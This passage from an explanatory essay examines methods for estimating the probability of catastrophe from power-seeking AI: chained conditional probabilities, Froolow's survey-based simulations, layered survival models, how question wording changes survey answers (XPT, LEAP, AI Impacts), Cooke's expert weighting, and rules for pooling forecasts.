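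Correlation makes both very safe and very dangerous worlds more common. It changes the arithmetic mean a lot but hardly changes the geometric mean of odds, so anyone who reports only the geometric mean could miss this effect.

### Chains that run the other way

The forecaster also has to decide which outcome to break into steps, catastrophe or survival. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's list may lead readers to underestimate the risk, because it sets out the steps to a catastrophe instead of the steps to a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Nate Soares, another reviewer, had a similar concern. He thought that survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. Using a shorter chain of three steps, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, he put the risk at more than 77%.

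An estimate of risk can depend heavily on whether a forecaster lists the steps to catastrophe or the steps to survival. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to any step they know little about. If they list six things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe, they get a 4.7% risk. Listing six things that must all go right for survival instead gives a 4.7% chance of survival, and so a 95.3% risk. The arithmetic can't establish which list better describes the world.

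Adding up many separate routes to a catastrophe is no more reliable than multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities. The essay *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this as the reverse of the fallacy Yudkowsky identified. When routes exclude one another, their probabilities add, so a small overestimate for each one produces a large overestimate of the total. For example, twenty such routes at 2% each total 40%, but if the correct figure for each is 0.5%, the true total is 10%.

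Carlsmith had raised most of these worries himself. He wrote that people may not fully take in the truth of earlier premises, that the number of premises may affect the answer, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. For example, somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Because of this last possibility, he regarded the product of the probabilities as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two.

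Carlsmith also tried two other versions of the argument. One had three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again came to about 5%. In the other, he estimated the probability that each step would fail, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. The agreement is little evidence that 5% is right, because he had deliberately made the versions consistent and admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

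### The defence of decomposition

Yudkowsky advised never using this style of reasoning. He was most scathing about a blog post by Jeff Kaufman on cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future technology will revive them. Kaufman had multiplied a long series of probabilities and concluded that cryonics was unlikely to work.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that his probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote in his post explained. He had left out alternative routes because he thought them negligible. For instance, he gave physical revival of the frozen body less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect tissue from freezing are so toxic. He accepted part of the criticism. His first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and he had since cut them down. He also agreed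 that it is very hard to imagine having seen several surprising successes, and that this is a reason to take such forecasts less seriously.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post showed how hard it can be to condition each probability on the earlier steps having succeeded. Kaufman's numbers implied about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and stay frozen successfully. If that did happen, there would probably be a reason, perhaps that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make most of the later problems less likely, including the failure to develop revival technology. To condition properly, Kaufman would have had to think of this and similar explanations, then adjust each of about 30 probabilities.

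Kaufman's main argument for the method is that it works elsewhere. Businesses estimate what share of website visitors will buy something by estimating the share who continue at each stage, and he wrote that these estimates do much better than guesses at the overall rate. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters there used decomposition all the time. The remark came from a Facebook discussion of Kaufman's post and was quoted in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. Neither example is very close to AI catastrophe. A business can measure how many visitors pass each stage, but nobody can observe how often misaligned AI systems disempower humanity.

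A better argument for decomposition is that judging a claim as a whole has the same problem, only less visibly. Replying to comments on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith pointed out that a forecaster who does this may overlook how many separate things the claim requires. Decomposition also gives critics something specific to dispute, which a single figure of 20% does not. Carlsmith's table shows that he and the superforecasters disagree mostly about what happens after AI systems begin to do serious damage, and hardly at all about whether people will want to build them.

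Forecasters can still use chains, but the fallacy is a reason to check them. They can estimate the probability of the whole outcome directly and compare it with the chain's result, merge steps that are hard to tell apart, and decompose the opposite outcome as well. If the estimates differ by a factor of ten, the chain has not settled the probability of the outcome.

### Froolow's synthetic forecasts

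Carlsmith's headline figure uses one number for each step. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Froolow (2022) instead applied the method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used on the Fermi paradox. Froolow entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI arrives. The fund had said that an estimate of 3% would be low enough to cause a major change in its direction.

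Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Froolow adapted the questions from Carlsmith's chain, but assumed that someone would invent AGI, set no deadline for the catastrophe, and added a step to exclude disasters in which people deliberately give an AI a catastrophic task.

| Step, given all the earlier ones | Average of all answers | Average of experts' answers |
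|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build at first than misaligned but attractive ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
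| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct estimate of the whole chain | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The product is lower than the direct estimate by about a fifth for the whole group and about a quarter for the experts. The multiple-stage fallacy would produce a gap in this direction, although this one is much smaller than the superforecasters' fivefold gap. Correlation between the answers could explain part of the gap. If people who worry about one step tend to worry about the others, the product of the group's averages is lower than the average of each person's own product, even when each person's answers are consistent.

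Froolow then created 5,000 synthetic forecasts. Each was the product of six probabilities, one drawn at random from the respondents' answers for each step. Low answers affect the product more than high ones. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%.

The geometric mean of odds of the synthetic forecasts was 1.6%, which became the headline figure. Their arithmetic mean was 9.65%, six times as high. Which mean is the better summary depends on how one should combine disagreeing forecasters. The risk was below 1% in 33.2% of the simulated worlds, below 3% in about half of them, and above 35% in 7.6%. Froolow concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

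Since the draws were independent, the arithmetic mean should be close to the product of the six averages, 18.7%. It is about nine percentage points lower, and with 5,000 draws, chance could explain perhaps one point of that gap. Some other feature of the spreadsheet must have lowered the risk, and the 1.6% would presumably have been higher without it.

When Froolow used only the experts' estimates, or adjusted figures from Carlsmith and ten of his reviewers, the share of worlds with a risk below 3% fell from about half to between 35% and 40%. When Froolow varied Carlsmith's own figures by no more than 1%, the spread disappeared and the result matched Carlsmith's. This confirms that the low-risk worlds come from the wide disagreement between respondents and not from a quirk of the multiplication.

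Froolow also acknowledged that the method is very sensitive to correlation. It mixes answers from different people, so it loses any tendency for one person to be consistently worried or consistently calm. Losing that correlation worked against the conclusion in the Fermi calculation, but here the effect is mixed. As the six-step example shows, restoring the correlation would probably produce more very safe worlds, which supports Froolow's conclusion, but also more very dangerous ones and a higher mean risk.

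One reader questioned what the shares of low-risk worlds mean. A 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball can be described as an even chance of facing a 9.9% or a 10.1% risk, as an even chance of 1% or 19%, or as a 90% chance of 0.1% and a 10% chance of 99.1%. All three descriptions can be true of the same situation, depending on which facts one treats as already settled. Under the last, someone could truthfully say that we very probably live in a low-risk world, although the danger is still 10%. Froolow's shares therefore describe how the survey answers combine. They measure how many futures are safe only if each combination of answers corresponds to a fact about the world that researchers could discover.

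### When the order of events matters

Every synthetic forecast used the same chain, so the simulation covered parameter uncertainty but not structural uncertainty, as Froolow acknowledged. A literature search had found only one structural model of AI catastrophe, Carlsmith's, along with ten reviews that put new numbers into it.

Carlsmith's chain contains no dates, so it cannot represent a world in which researchers solve alignment after AGI is invented but before it causes a catastrophe. In a follow-up essay, Froolow turned the chain into a race between a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, a complete solution to alignment, and an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic or a permanent totalitarian regime. Each simulation drew dates from the survey answers and recorded which event came first. Froolow fixed each step's probability at its average, so any change in the result would come from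 the new structure.

The risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%, because about a fifth of survey respondents expected alignment to be solved before a catastrophe. A model that used only the median dates would miss this possibility. The median date was between 2054 and 2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for solving alignment, so in that model the solution would always arrive too late. Moving the date of invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because it left more time for alignment research.

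Part of the fall from 9.8% to 6.7% comes from simulations in which an unrelated disaster happened first, so that part is not reassuring. The model also assumes that a single breakthrough reduces the danger to zero, which Froolow later thought might be too strict a definition of success. And if a simulation pairs one person's date for catastrophe with another's date for alignment, it can produce an order of events that neither of them expects. The 6.7% is therefore no more authoritative than the 9.8%, but the difference shows that one plausible change to the model's structure can change the estimate by about a third, even when the probability of each step stays the same.

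### Layers of protection

Other models begin with the ways in which humanity might survive. In an article on AI "survival stories", the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne described four layers of protection:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that do not lead it to destroy humanity.
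- People can reliably detect and disable systems that do have such goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. The chance of this is again a product of conditional probabilities, each the chance that a layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of these chances is 50%, the result is 6.25%.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argued that even someone with no information about the layers should give a higher figure, because people will probably rely on AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is itself aligned. Grossi split oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that do not, and treated the two as equally likely to be the ones that work. Once alignment has failed, the methods that depend on it are useless, so the chance that oversight succeeds drops from 50% to 25%. The overall risk rises by half, to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75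 = 9.4%. Adding a third kind of oversight, which depends on a successful ban on research, brings the total to 10.4%.

The dependence between layers is real, but the argument's exact figures vary with how many kinds of oversight one lists. Grossi concedes that the principle behind them, giving equal probabilities to possibilities one cannot tell apart, is controversial. Even if oversight were certain to fail once alignment had failed, the risk would be 12.5%, so dependence on this one layer can at most double the original estimate.

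Attempts to build one layer may weaken another, and this effect cannot be represented by multiplying four numbers. In Grossi's example, an alarming accident leads governments to cut off funding for AI research. A powerful system still emerges, more slowly and mostly by improving itself. People are less able to control it because their own research has fallen behind, so the failed ban has made oversight less likely to succeed. To represent this, a model would need different probabilities of successful oversight depending on whether a ban had been tried.

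Layers that nobody has thought of are even harder to include. Adding a fifth layer for unknown survival stories, with a 50% chance of failing, would halve the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%. But if the unknown stories were four separate layers, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk would be 0.4%. Grossi sees no sensible basis for choosing between such figures, or even for setting a range. On this view, a forecaster can only give the chance of catastrophe on a stated assumption about the unknown layers.

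## Experiments and surveys on how the question is asked

The probabilities in Carlsmith's and Froolow's chains are people's answers to questions, and changing how a question is asked can change the answer by more than any correlation between steps can. In one survey, members of the public put the chance of human extinction at 5%, but at 1 in 15 million when the researchers asked again in a different way.

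### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons estimated risks up to the year 2100 and tried to persuade one another. For comparison, FRI asked 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, some of the same questions, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with FRI.

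The graduates first answered in percentages. FRI then showed people from the same sample about ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each risk.

| Median estimate | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100 caused by AI |
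|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, as "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, and its estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million. With a world population of 8 billion, a 2% chance corresponds to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270.

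The follow-up changed at least two things, the answer format and the examples, so their separate effects can't be determined from it. Being asked again may also have suggested to people that their first answer was wrong. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader blamed the format, because people mostly see odds used for very rare events, such as lottery wins, and percentages for events that could go either way, such as elections. Another reader suspected that the examples of rare events acted as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it.

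The second reader proposed an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, and another would answer as "1 in X" after seeing common ones, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the examples matter more, the group answering in percentages should give the smaller estimates. To measure the separate effects of format and examples, researchers would need to test all four combinations.

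Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described a partial test in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024) as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. FRI asked the public again with the lowest examples removed, and several people chose whichever example was now the lowest. The examples clearly influenced those respondents. But, as Karger pointed out, the respondents may only have meant that the risk is very low, in which case their number is not really an estimate.

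Research on everyday risks suggests that the format matters too. In an experiment reported in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people perceived the same risk as 30 percentage points higher when it was written as "1 in X" than as a percentage. If "1 in 50" sounds worse than "2%", equally worried people should give a smaller probability when they answer in the "1 in X" format. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, people in Scotland produced the numbers themselves, and answers about how many slopes or days out of 100 would have an avalanche were in some cases lower than answers in percentages. Neither study can explain a shift from 5% to 1 in 15 million, because the smallest risk in the COVID-19 experiment was 0.1% and the avalanche study accepted only whole numbers out of 100.

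*Cognitive uncertainty* describes a general tendency, in experiments and surveys, to overestimate the probability of unlikely events and underestimate that of likely ones. Karger gave a possible example. When a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist, and then suggested about 15%. But this tendency doesn't show that the lower figures are more thoughtful. It implies that 5% is too high only if extinction really is unlikely, which is what the survey was meant to find out.

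There is also reason to doubt the estimate of 1 in 15 million. On Ritchie's scale of improbable events, a supernova close enough to Earth to have significant biological effects scores 8.8, which is about 1 in 630 million per year, or 1 in 8 million over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. The median respondent therefore rated extinction from all causes, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, as about half as likely as such a supernova. The supernova might not kill everyone, so the two estimates do not strictly contradict each other, but few people would defend both after comparing them.

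A natural next step is to ask experts and superforecasters the "1 in X" questions. Karger said in September 2024 that FRI had not yet done so, and nobody appears to have published such a test since. An FRI employee in the online discussion expected a smaller effect in these groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The reader who blamed the format replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the superforecasters' estimate for AI fell by three orders of magnitude and the experts' fell by four, the estimates would be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, and the two groups would almost agree.

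### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys about when AI will reach some milestone usually use one of two formats. With fixed years, respondents give the probability that the milestone will have happened by a given year, such as 2040. With fixed probabilities, they give the year by which it has a given chance, such as 50%, of having happened. Answers in both formats are points on the same curve of probability by year, so someone who names 2045 as the year with a 50% chance should answer 50% when asked about 2045.

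The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times, and their answers have tended to imply later dates when the survey fixes the years and asks for probabilities than when it fixes the probabilities and asks for years. One possible reason is that asking for the year with a 10% chance implies that such a year exists, whereas someone asked about the next ten years can easily answer 0% or 1%. A forecaster who uses a median date from one of these surveys therefore needs to know which format produced it.

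A change in the description of the milestone had a much larger effect. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date by which machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The size of the gap surprised the researchers. Respondents may have had reasons for it, such as a belief that customers will always want human priests or nurses, although the survey asked what would be feasible.

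The same survey asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Another version of the question asked for the probability of this happening because people are unable to control advanced AI systems. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first, but the survey's result for it was higher. If different people answered the two versions, it's possible that no one contradicted themselves, but the two results still cannot both be sound estimates of what AI researchers believe. A vivid description of how a disaster would happen may make it seem more likely, even though each added detail rules out some of the ways it could happen.

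More recent surveys have kept the two formats for dates. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which asked AI researchers and the public when AI might have experiences of its own, asked each respondent either for probabilities at fixed dates or for dates at fixed probabilities. Its instructions for the fixed-date version explain what 0%, 50% and 100% mean, and what it means to be above or below 50%, but they don't help respondents decide between 1% and 0.001%. The lack of guidance matters little for an event that most people consider reasonably likely, but the XPT follow-up suggests that it matters a great deal for extinction.

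### A share of votes read as a probability

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, FRI's largest current survey, also shows how easily a question can go wrong. It reports on monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. FRI first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

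But the survey question was what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. The answers were therefore forecasts of vote shares. As critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out, predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is different from giving them a 55% chance of winning.

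Suppose a respondent thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the respondent expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it does not, expects 20% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway. The expected vote share is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

FRI scored the answers by squared error, so a respondent's best answer was this expected share. Under absolute error, the best answer would have been the median share, 20%. Both differ from the respondent's actual probability of 23%.

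Inferring a respondent's probability of rapid progress from their answer is just as uncertain. If a respondent with the same view of the panel answered 23%, their probability would be only about 4%. The same answer would imply a probability of about 33% if they expected 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 5% to choose it otherwise. The answer is guaranteed to equal the respondent's probability only if they expect the whole panel to vote correctly.

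The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the point and changed the text. In the new wording, recorded in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The correction makes the report accurate, but it cannot show which question people answered. The scenario descriptions run to several pages, and at least one respondent, an experienced superforecaster, admitted giving the probability of the scenario itself.

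FRI staff also defended the design by arguing that reasonable people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question could never be scored, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. They trusted the panel's collective judgement more than any individual's. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued more broadly for using such "intersubjective" measures to supplement accuracy in fields where outcomes become known too late. These measures assess people by how well they predict others' judgements.

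Some experimental evidence supports that idea. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a study that split 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500 and asked them questions whose answers would soon be known. One group had no incentive to be accurate, the second earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first. But the third group predicted other people's probabilities, while the LEAP question asked for a share of votes, so this evidence does not justify treating the LEAP answers as probabilities.

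The blogger titotal, who published the fullest analysis of the error, suggested asking several questions instead of one. Respondents would give their own probability of each scenario, then the chance that it will be the panel's most common choice, and perhaps the share of the panel they expect to agree with them if it happens. FRI could score the answers about the panel and report the answers to the first question as what experts believe. This would take respondents longer, and FRI was already worried about the length of its surveys.

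Critics also objected that even the slow scenario has household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, which left no option for respondents who expected less. FRI replied that the question asked only for the best match, so "slow" also covers every slower world. On that reading, the 28% for "slow" includes anyone who expected almost no progress, and it does not imply support for the details of the slow scenario. FRI agreed to add the words "best matching" to its description of the results.

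### Percentiles or fixed ranges

For a quantity such as the price of a chip or the compute in a training run, researchers can divide the possible values into ranges and ask a forecaster for the probability of each. They can also fix the probabilities and ask for the corresponding values, which are the forecaster's percentiles.

Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, compared two ways of asking for a forecast in an FRI experiment with 1,147 people. One question asked for the value of the US dollar in Russian roubles on 31 May 2024. In the range format, respondents divided 100% among five ranges, from "less than 80" to "95 or more". In the percentile format, they gave five values, which they thought the exchange rate had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. There were 30 such questions, in five sets of six. Each person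 answered two of the sets twice, several surveys apart, and switched formats the second time.

They mainly measured reliability, meaning how consistently the scores separated good forecasters from bad ones.

| Measure | Ranges | Percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of scores within a set of six questions (1 is perfect) | 0.06 to 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.76 |
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys | 0.26 | 0.58 |
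| Share of the variation in accuracy that scores from the other surveys explained | 17% | 66% |

The percentile format did much better on all three measures, and Zhu and colleagues recommend it especially for finding talented forecasters. One possible reason is that, in their simulations, most forecasts in the range format received similar scores when the outcome was close to what people expected. When the outcome was surprising, the only perfect scores went to poor forecasters who had put extreme probabilities on an unlikely range and got lucky.

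Reliable forecasts can still be consistently wrong, and the two formats used different scoring rules, so the experiment cannot show which one produces forecasts closer to the truth. Some respondents did not understand the percentile format. They listed values that fell as the percentages rose, or values that rose and then fell, as if they were drawing a bell curve. A survey website could reject such answers automatically, but a valid second answer would not prove that the respondent had understood the question.

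For quantities that span many orders of magnitude, percentiles have a further advantage that could not have shown up in questions about exchange rates. With fixed ranges, whoever writes the survey has to decide in advance where the plausible values lie. Suppose a survey about the compute needed for some AI capability offers five ranges, the highest being "10^30 FLOP or more". A respondent with no idea might give each range 20%. If the survey split the top range into four, the same respondent might give each of the eight ranges 12.5%, and their probability that the capability needs at least 10^30 FLOP would rise from 20% to 50%. The original version also cannot distinguish someone who expects 10^31 FLOP from someone who expects 10^41. Percentiles avoid both problems if respondents are comfortable writing numbers as powers of ten.

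### Overconfident intervals and Cooke's method

People's intervals are usually too narrow, whichever format a survey uses. When researchers ask for 90% intervals on questions with known answers, the truth often falls outside far more than 10% of them. If a forecaster's "90%" intervals contain the truth half the time and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the intervals would have to be 2.4 times as wide on that scale to contain the truth 90% of the time. Correcting for overconfidence alone would then widen a range of 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP to roughly 10^22 to 10^36, adding eight orders of magnitude.

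Formal protocols for interviewing experts are designed to limit the effect of how questions are asked. In some, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, so that the best guess does not become an anchor. In others, experts write down their estimates privately, discuss why they differ, and then revise them.

The risk analyst Roger Cooke went further and made experts prove that their intervals deserve trust. In his "classical model", which he set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question. Some of these are seed questions, whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn but the experts do not. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, and for a well-calibrated expert the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Cooke compares these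 expected shares, p, with the observed shares, s:

D = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

With N seed questions, 2 × N × D approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, which is commonly used to test whether differences between observed and expected counts could be due to chance. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by luck. Suppose an expert gives 90% intervals for 20 seed questions. If two true answers fall outside the intervals, one on each side, the observed shares match the expected ones exactly and the score is 1. If eight fall outside, four on each side, D is 0.31, 2 × N × D is 12.4, and the score is about 0.006.

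An expert could achieve good calibration with intervals so wide that they are useless, so the method also gives each expert an information score. The score uses the same formula to compare the probability the expert gave each of the four intervals with the share of the plausible range that interval covers. An expert who puts 90% of the probability into a small part of the range gets a high score. The expert's weight is the product of the calibration and information scores, or zero if calibration falls below a chosen cutoff. Calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds, while information scores usually differ much less, so narrow intervals rarely make up for poor calibration.

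For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the analyst takes logarithms before calculating the information score. Suppose the plausible range for a compute requirement is 10^25 to 10^33 FLOP. One expert's percentiles are 10^26, 10^29 and 10^32, and another's are 10^28, 10^29 and 10^30. The second expert's answer is about 13 times as informative on a logarithmic scale, but only 1.4 times as informative on a linear scale. This is because about 90% of the linear range lies above 10^32, so both experts appear to concentrate their probability near the bottom.

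The scale also determines how the analyst fills in the gaps between percentiles. The first expert puts 45% of the probability between 10^29 and 10^32 FLOP. Spreading it evenly over the exponents gives each order of magnitude 15%, while spreading it evenly over FLOP gives the last order of magnitude about 40%. The expert specified neither, so the choice of scale adds an assumption that the expert didn't state.

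Cooke's method needs good seed questions, which are hard to find for AI. Researchers could ask about the training compute of next year's largest model, but someone who predicts that well may know nothing about how much compute it would take to automate a company. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that XPT participants' accuracy on resolved questions did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk. Weighting participants by short-run accuracy would therefore probably have done little to settle their disagreement about extinction.

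### Ways to ask about tiny probabilities

Asking for percentiles helps with quantities, but a single event such as extinction has only one probability to elicit, and it may be very small. Morris (2023), writing with FRI in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, said that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but tend to greatly overestimate them when asked to think about such events. If forecasters cannot tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, some supporters of the precautionary principle would treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger one. A reader replied that people probably say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% more often than the reverse, because they hardly ever think about probabilities as small as 0.000001%.

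One remedy is to ask for comparisons instead of numbers. Psychologists who measure how people perceive brightness or loudness often ask whether one stimulus is stronger than another. FRI planned to ask in the same way whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. Karger demonstrated the idea on Luisa Rodriguez during their interview. Rodriguez first estimated an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting at less than one in a million. After learning that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger gave the correct figure as about 1 in 50,000, so her error fell from more than a factor of 20 to a factor of 1.4.

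This was a demonstration with one person, and it differs from the XPT follow-up in how useful the examples were. Rodriguez could compare stings with lightning because both are accidents that kill a few people every year, and the comparison raised her estimate. People can't infer much about AI from the number of lightning deaths, so respondents in the follow-up had less to reason with and may have used the examples mainly as a guide to what kind of number the researchers expected.

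Another suggestion, from a reader of Morris's post, is to ask for the probability in steps. The respondent first picks a range, such as 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrows it down. Respondents need no knowledge of lightning and must choose the order of magnitude deliberately. The same reader suggested showing people what their answers imply. Someone who gives 1% for extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% for extinction from natural pandemics would learn that they attribute 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and could revise either number.

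A slider marked in log odds would do something similar visually. On an ordinary slider 20 centimetres long, all probabilities below 1% fall within the first two millimetres, and if the slider accepts only whole numbers, as in the avalanche study, zero is the only one of them respondents can choose. On a slider that runs from odds of 1:1,000,000 to 1,000,000:1, with equal space for every factor of ten, probabilities below 1% take up a third of the length. But the designer has to choose where the slider ends, and respondents might push it to the low end, just as some people in FRI's follow-up picked the lowest example.

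Better question formats cannot help if people have the wrong event in mind. In the XPT, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Another reader of Morris's post suspected that many forecasters had instead imagined the loss of 99% to 99.99% of the population. Even at 99.99%, 800,000 people would be left, 160 times the threshold. The reader suggested asking about increasingly severe losses to see whether people's estimates fall as the definition gets stricter.

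Researchers can test how well these formats work on questions with known answers. In the 2024 interview, Karger described a large experiment, led by the psychologist Pavel Atanasov, on events with low and moderate probabilities. After a few hundred people had made forecasts, some formats were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not yet know whether the pattern would last. FRI also planned to test whether top forecasters' judgements of tiny probabilities contradict one another, and to have them forecast events in simulated worlds where the researchers set the true probabilities.

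Findings from questions about lightning deaths are hard to extend to questions about human extinction. Karger hoped to do this gradually, for instance by asking about lightning deaths 50 years from now, for which past statistics are still relevant but less reliable. Each such step tests how people handle a little more uncertainty, but extinction has never happened, so there is no known answer to check those estimates against. A question format might also work well for lightning because it helps people recall accidents they have heard about, which would not help them estimate the risk of extinction.

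For extinction, experiments can only measure how much answers change with the way the question is asked and whether they are consistent. Checking consistency can reveal bad estimates, as it did when AI researchers rated a narrow catastrophe as more likely than a broad one. But consistent estimates can still be wrong, since someone who divides all their probabilities of extinction by a thousand will be just as consistent as before. Karger advised treating the elicitation method as another source of uncertainty and widening a model's inputs accordingly. If the public's two answers were the only guide, the input for the probability of extinction from AI would have to range from 1 in 30 million to 1 in 50.

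## Combining forecasters who differ by factors of a thousand

Model builders usually need a single number for each input. Suppose the only evidence is the public's two median answers about extinction caused by AI, 1 in 50 and 1 in 30 million. Averaging the probabilities gives 1%, while averaging their log odds gives about 1 in 38,000, which is lower by a factor of nearly 400.

Both methods are standard, and which one is right depends on how the forecasters arrived at their numbers. They may have weighed different evidence about the same question, or they may be working from rival theories, only one of which can be true.

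### Four pooling rules

Suppose n forecasters give an event the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, or odds of o₁ to oₙ. The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

Statisticians call this a linear pool, and often give some forecasters more weight than others. The median is the middle probability when the forecasts are in order of size, or the midpoint of the middle two if n is even. The geometric mean of odds is

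o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), which converts back to p = o ÷ (1 + o)

This is the same as averaging the log odds. The version for more than two outcomes, the logarithmic pool, takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Finally, extremizing moves a pooled forecast further from 50% by raising its odds to a power d greater than 1:

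extremized odds = o^d

If three forecasters give odds of 1:1000, 1:100 and 1:10 (probabilities of 0.1%, 0.99% and 9.1%), the arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 3.4%, and almost nine-tenths of it comes from the highest forecast. The median is 0.99%. The base-10 log odds are −3, −2 and −1, which average −2, so the geometric mean of odds is 1:100, the same as the median. If the lowest forecast dropped to 1:1,000,000, the arithmetic mean would barely change and the median would not change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 1:1000.

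The geometric mean of probabilities gives inconsistent answers unless it is rescaled. A comment on the blog post *Aggregating forecasts* gives an example in which one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 80% and another puts it at 99%. The geometric mean is 89.0% for rain and 4.5% for no rain, which add up to only 93.5%. Dividing each by the total gives 95.2% for rain, exactly the same probability as taking the geometric mean of the odds.

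### The case for averaging log odds

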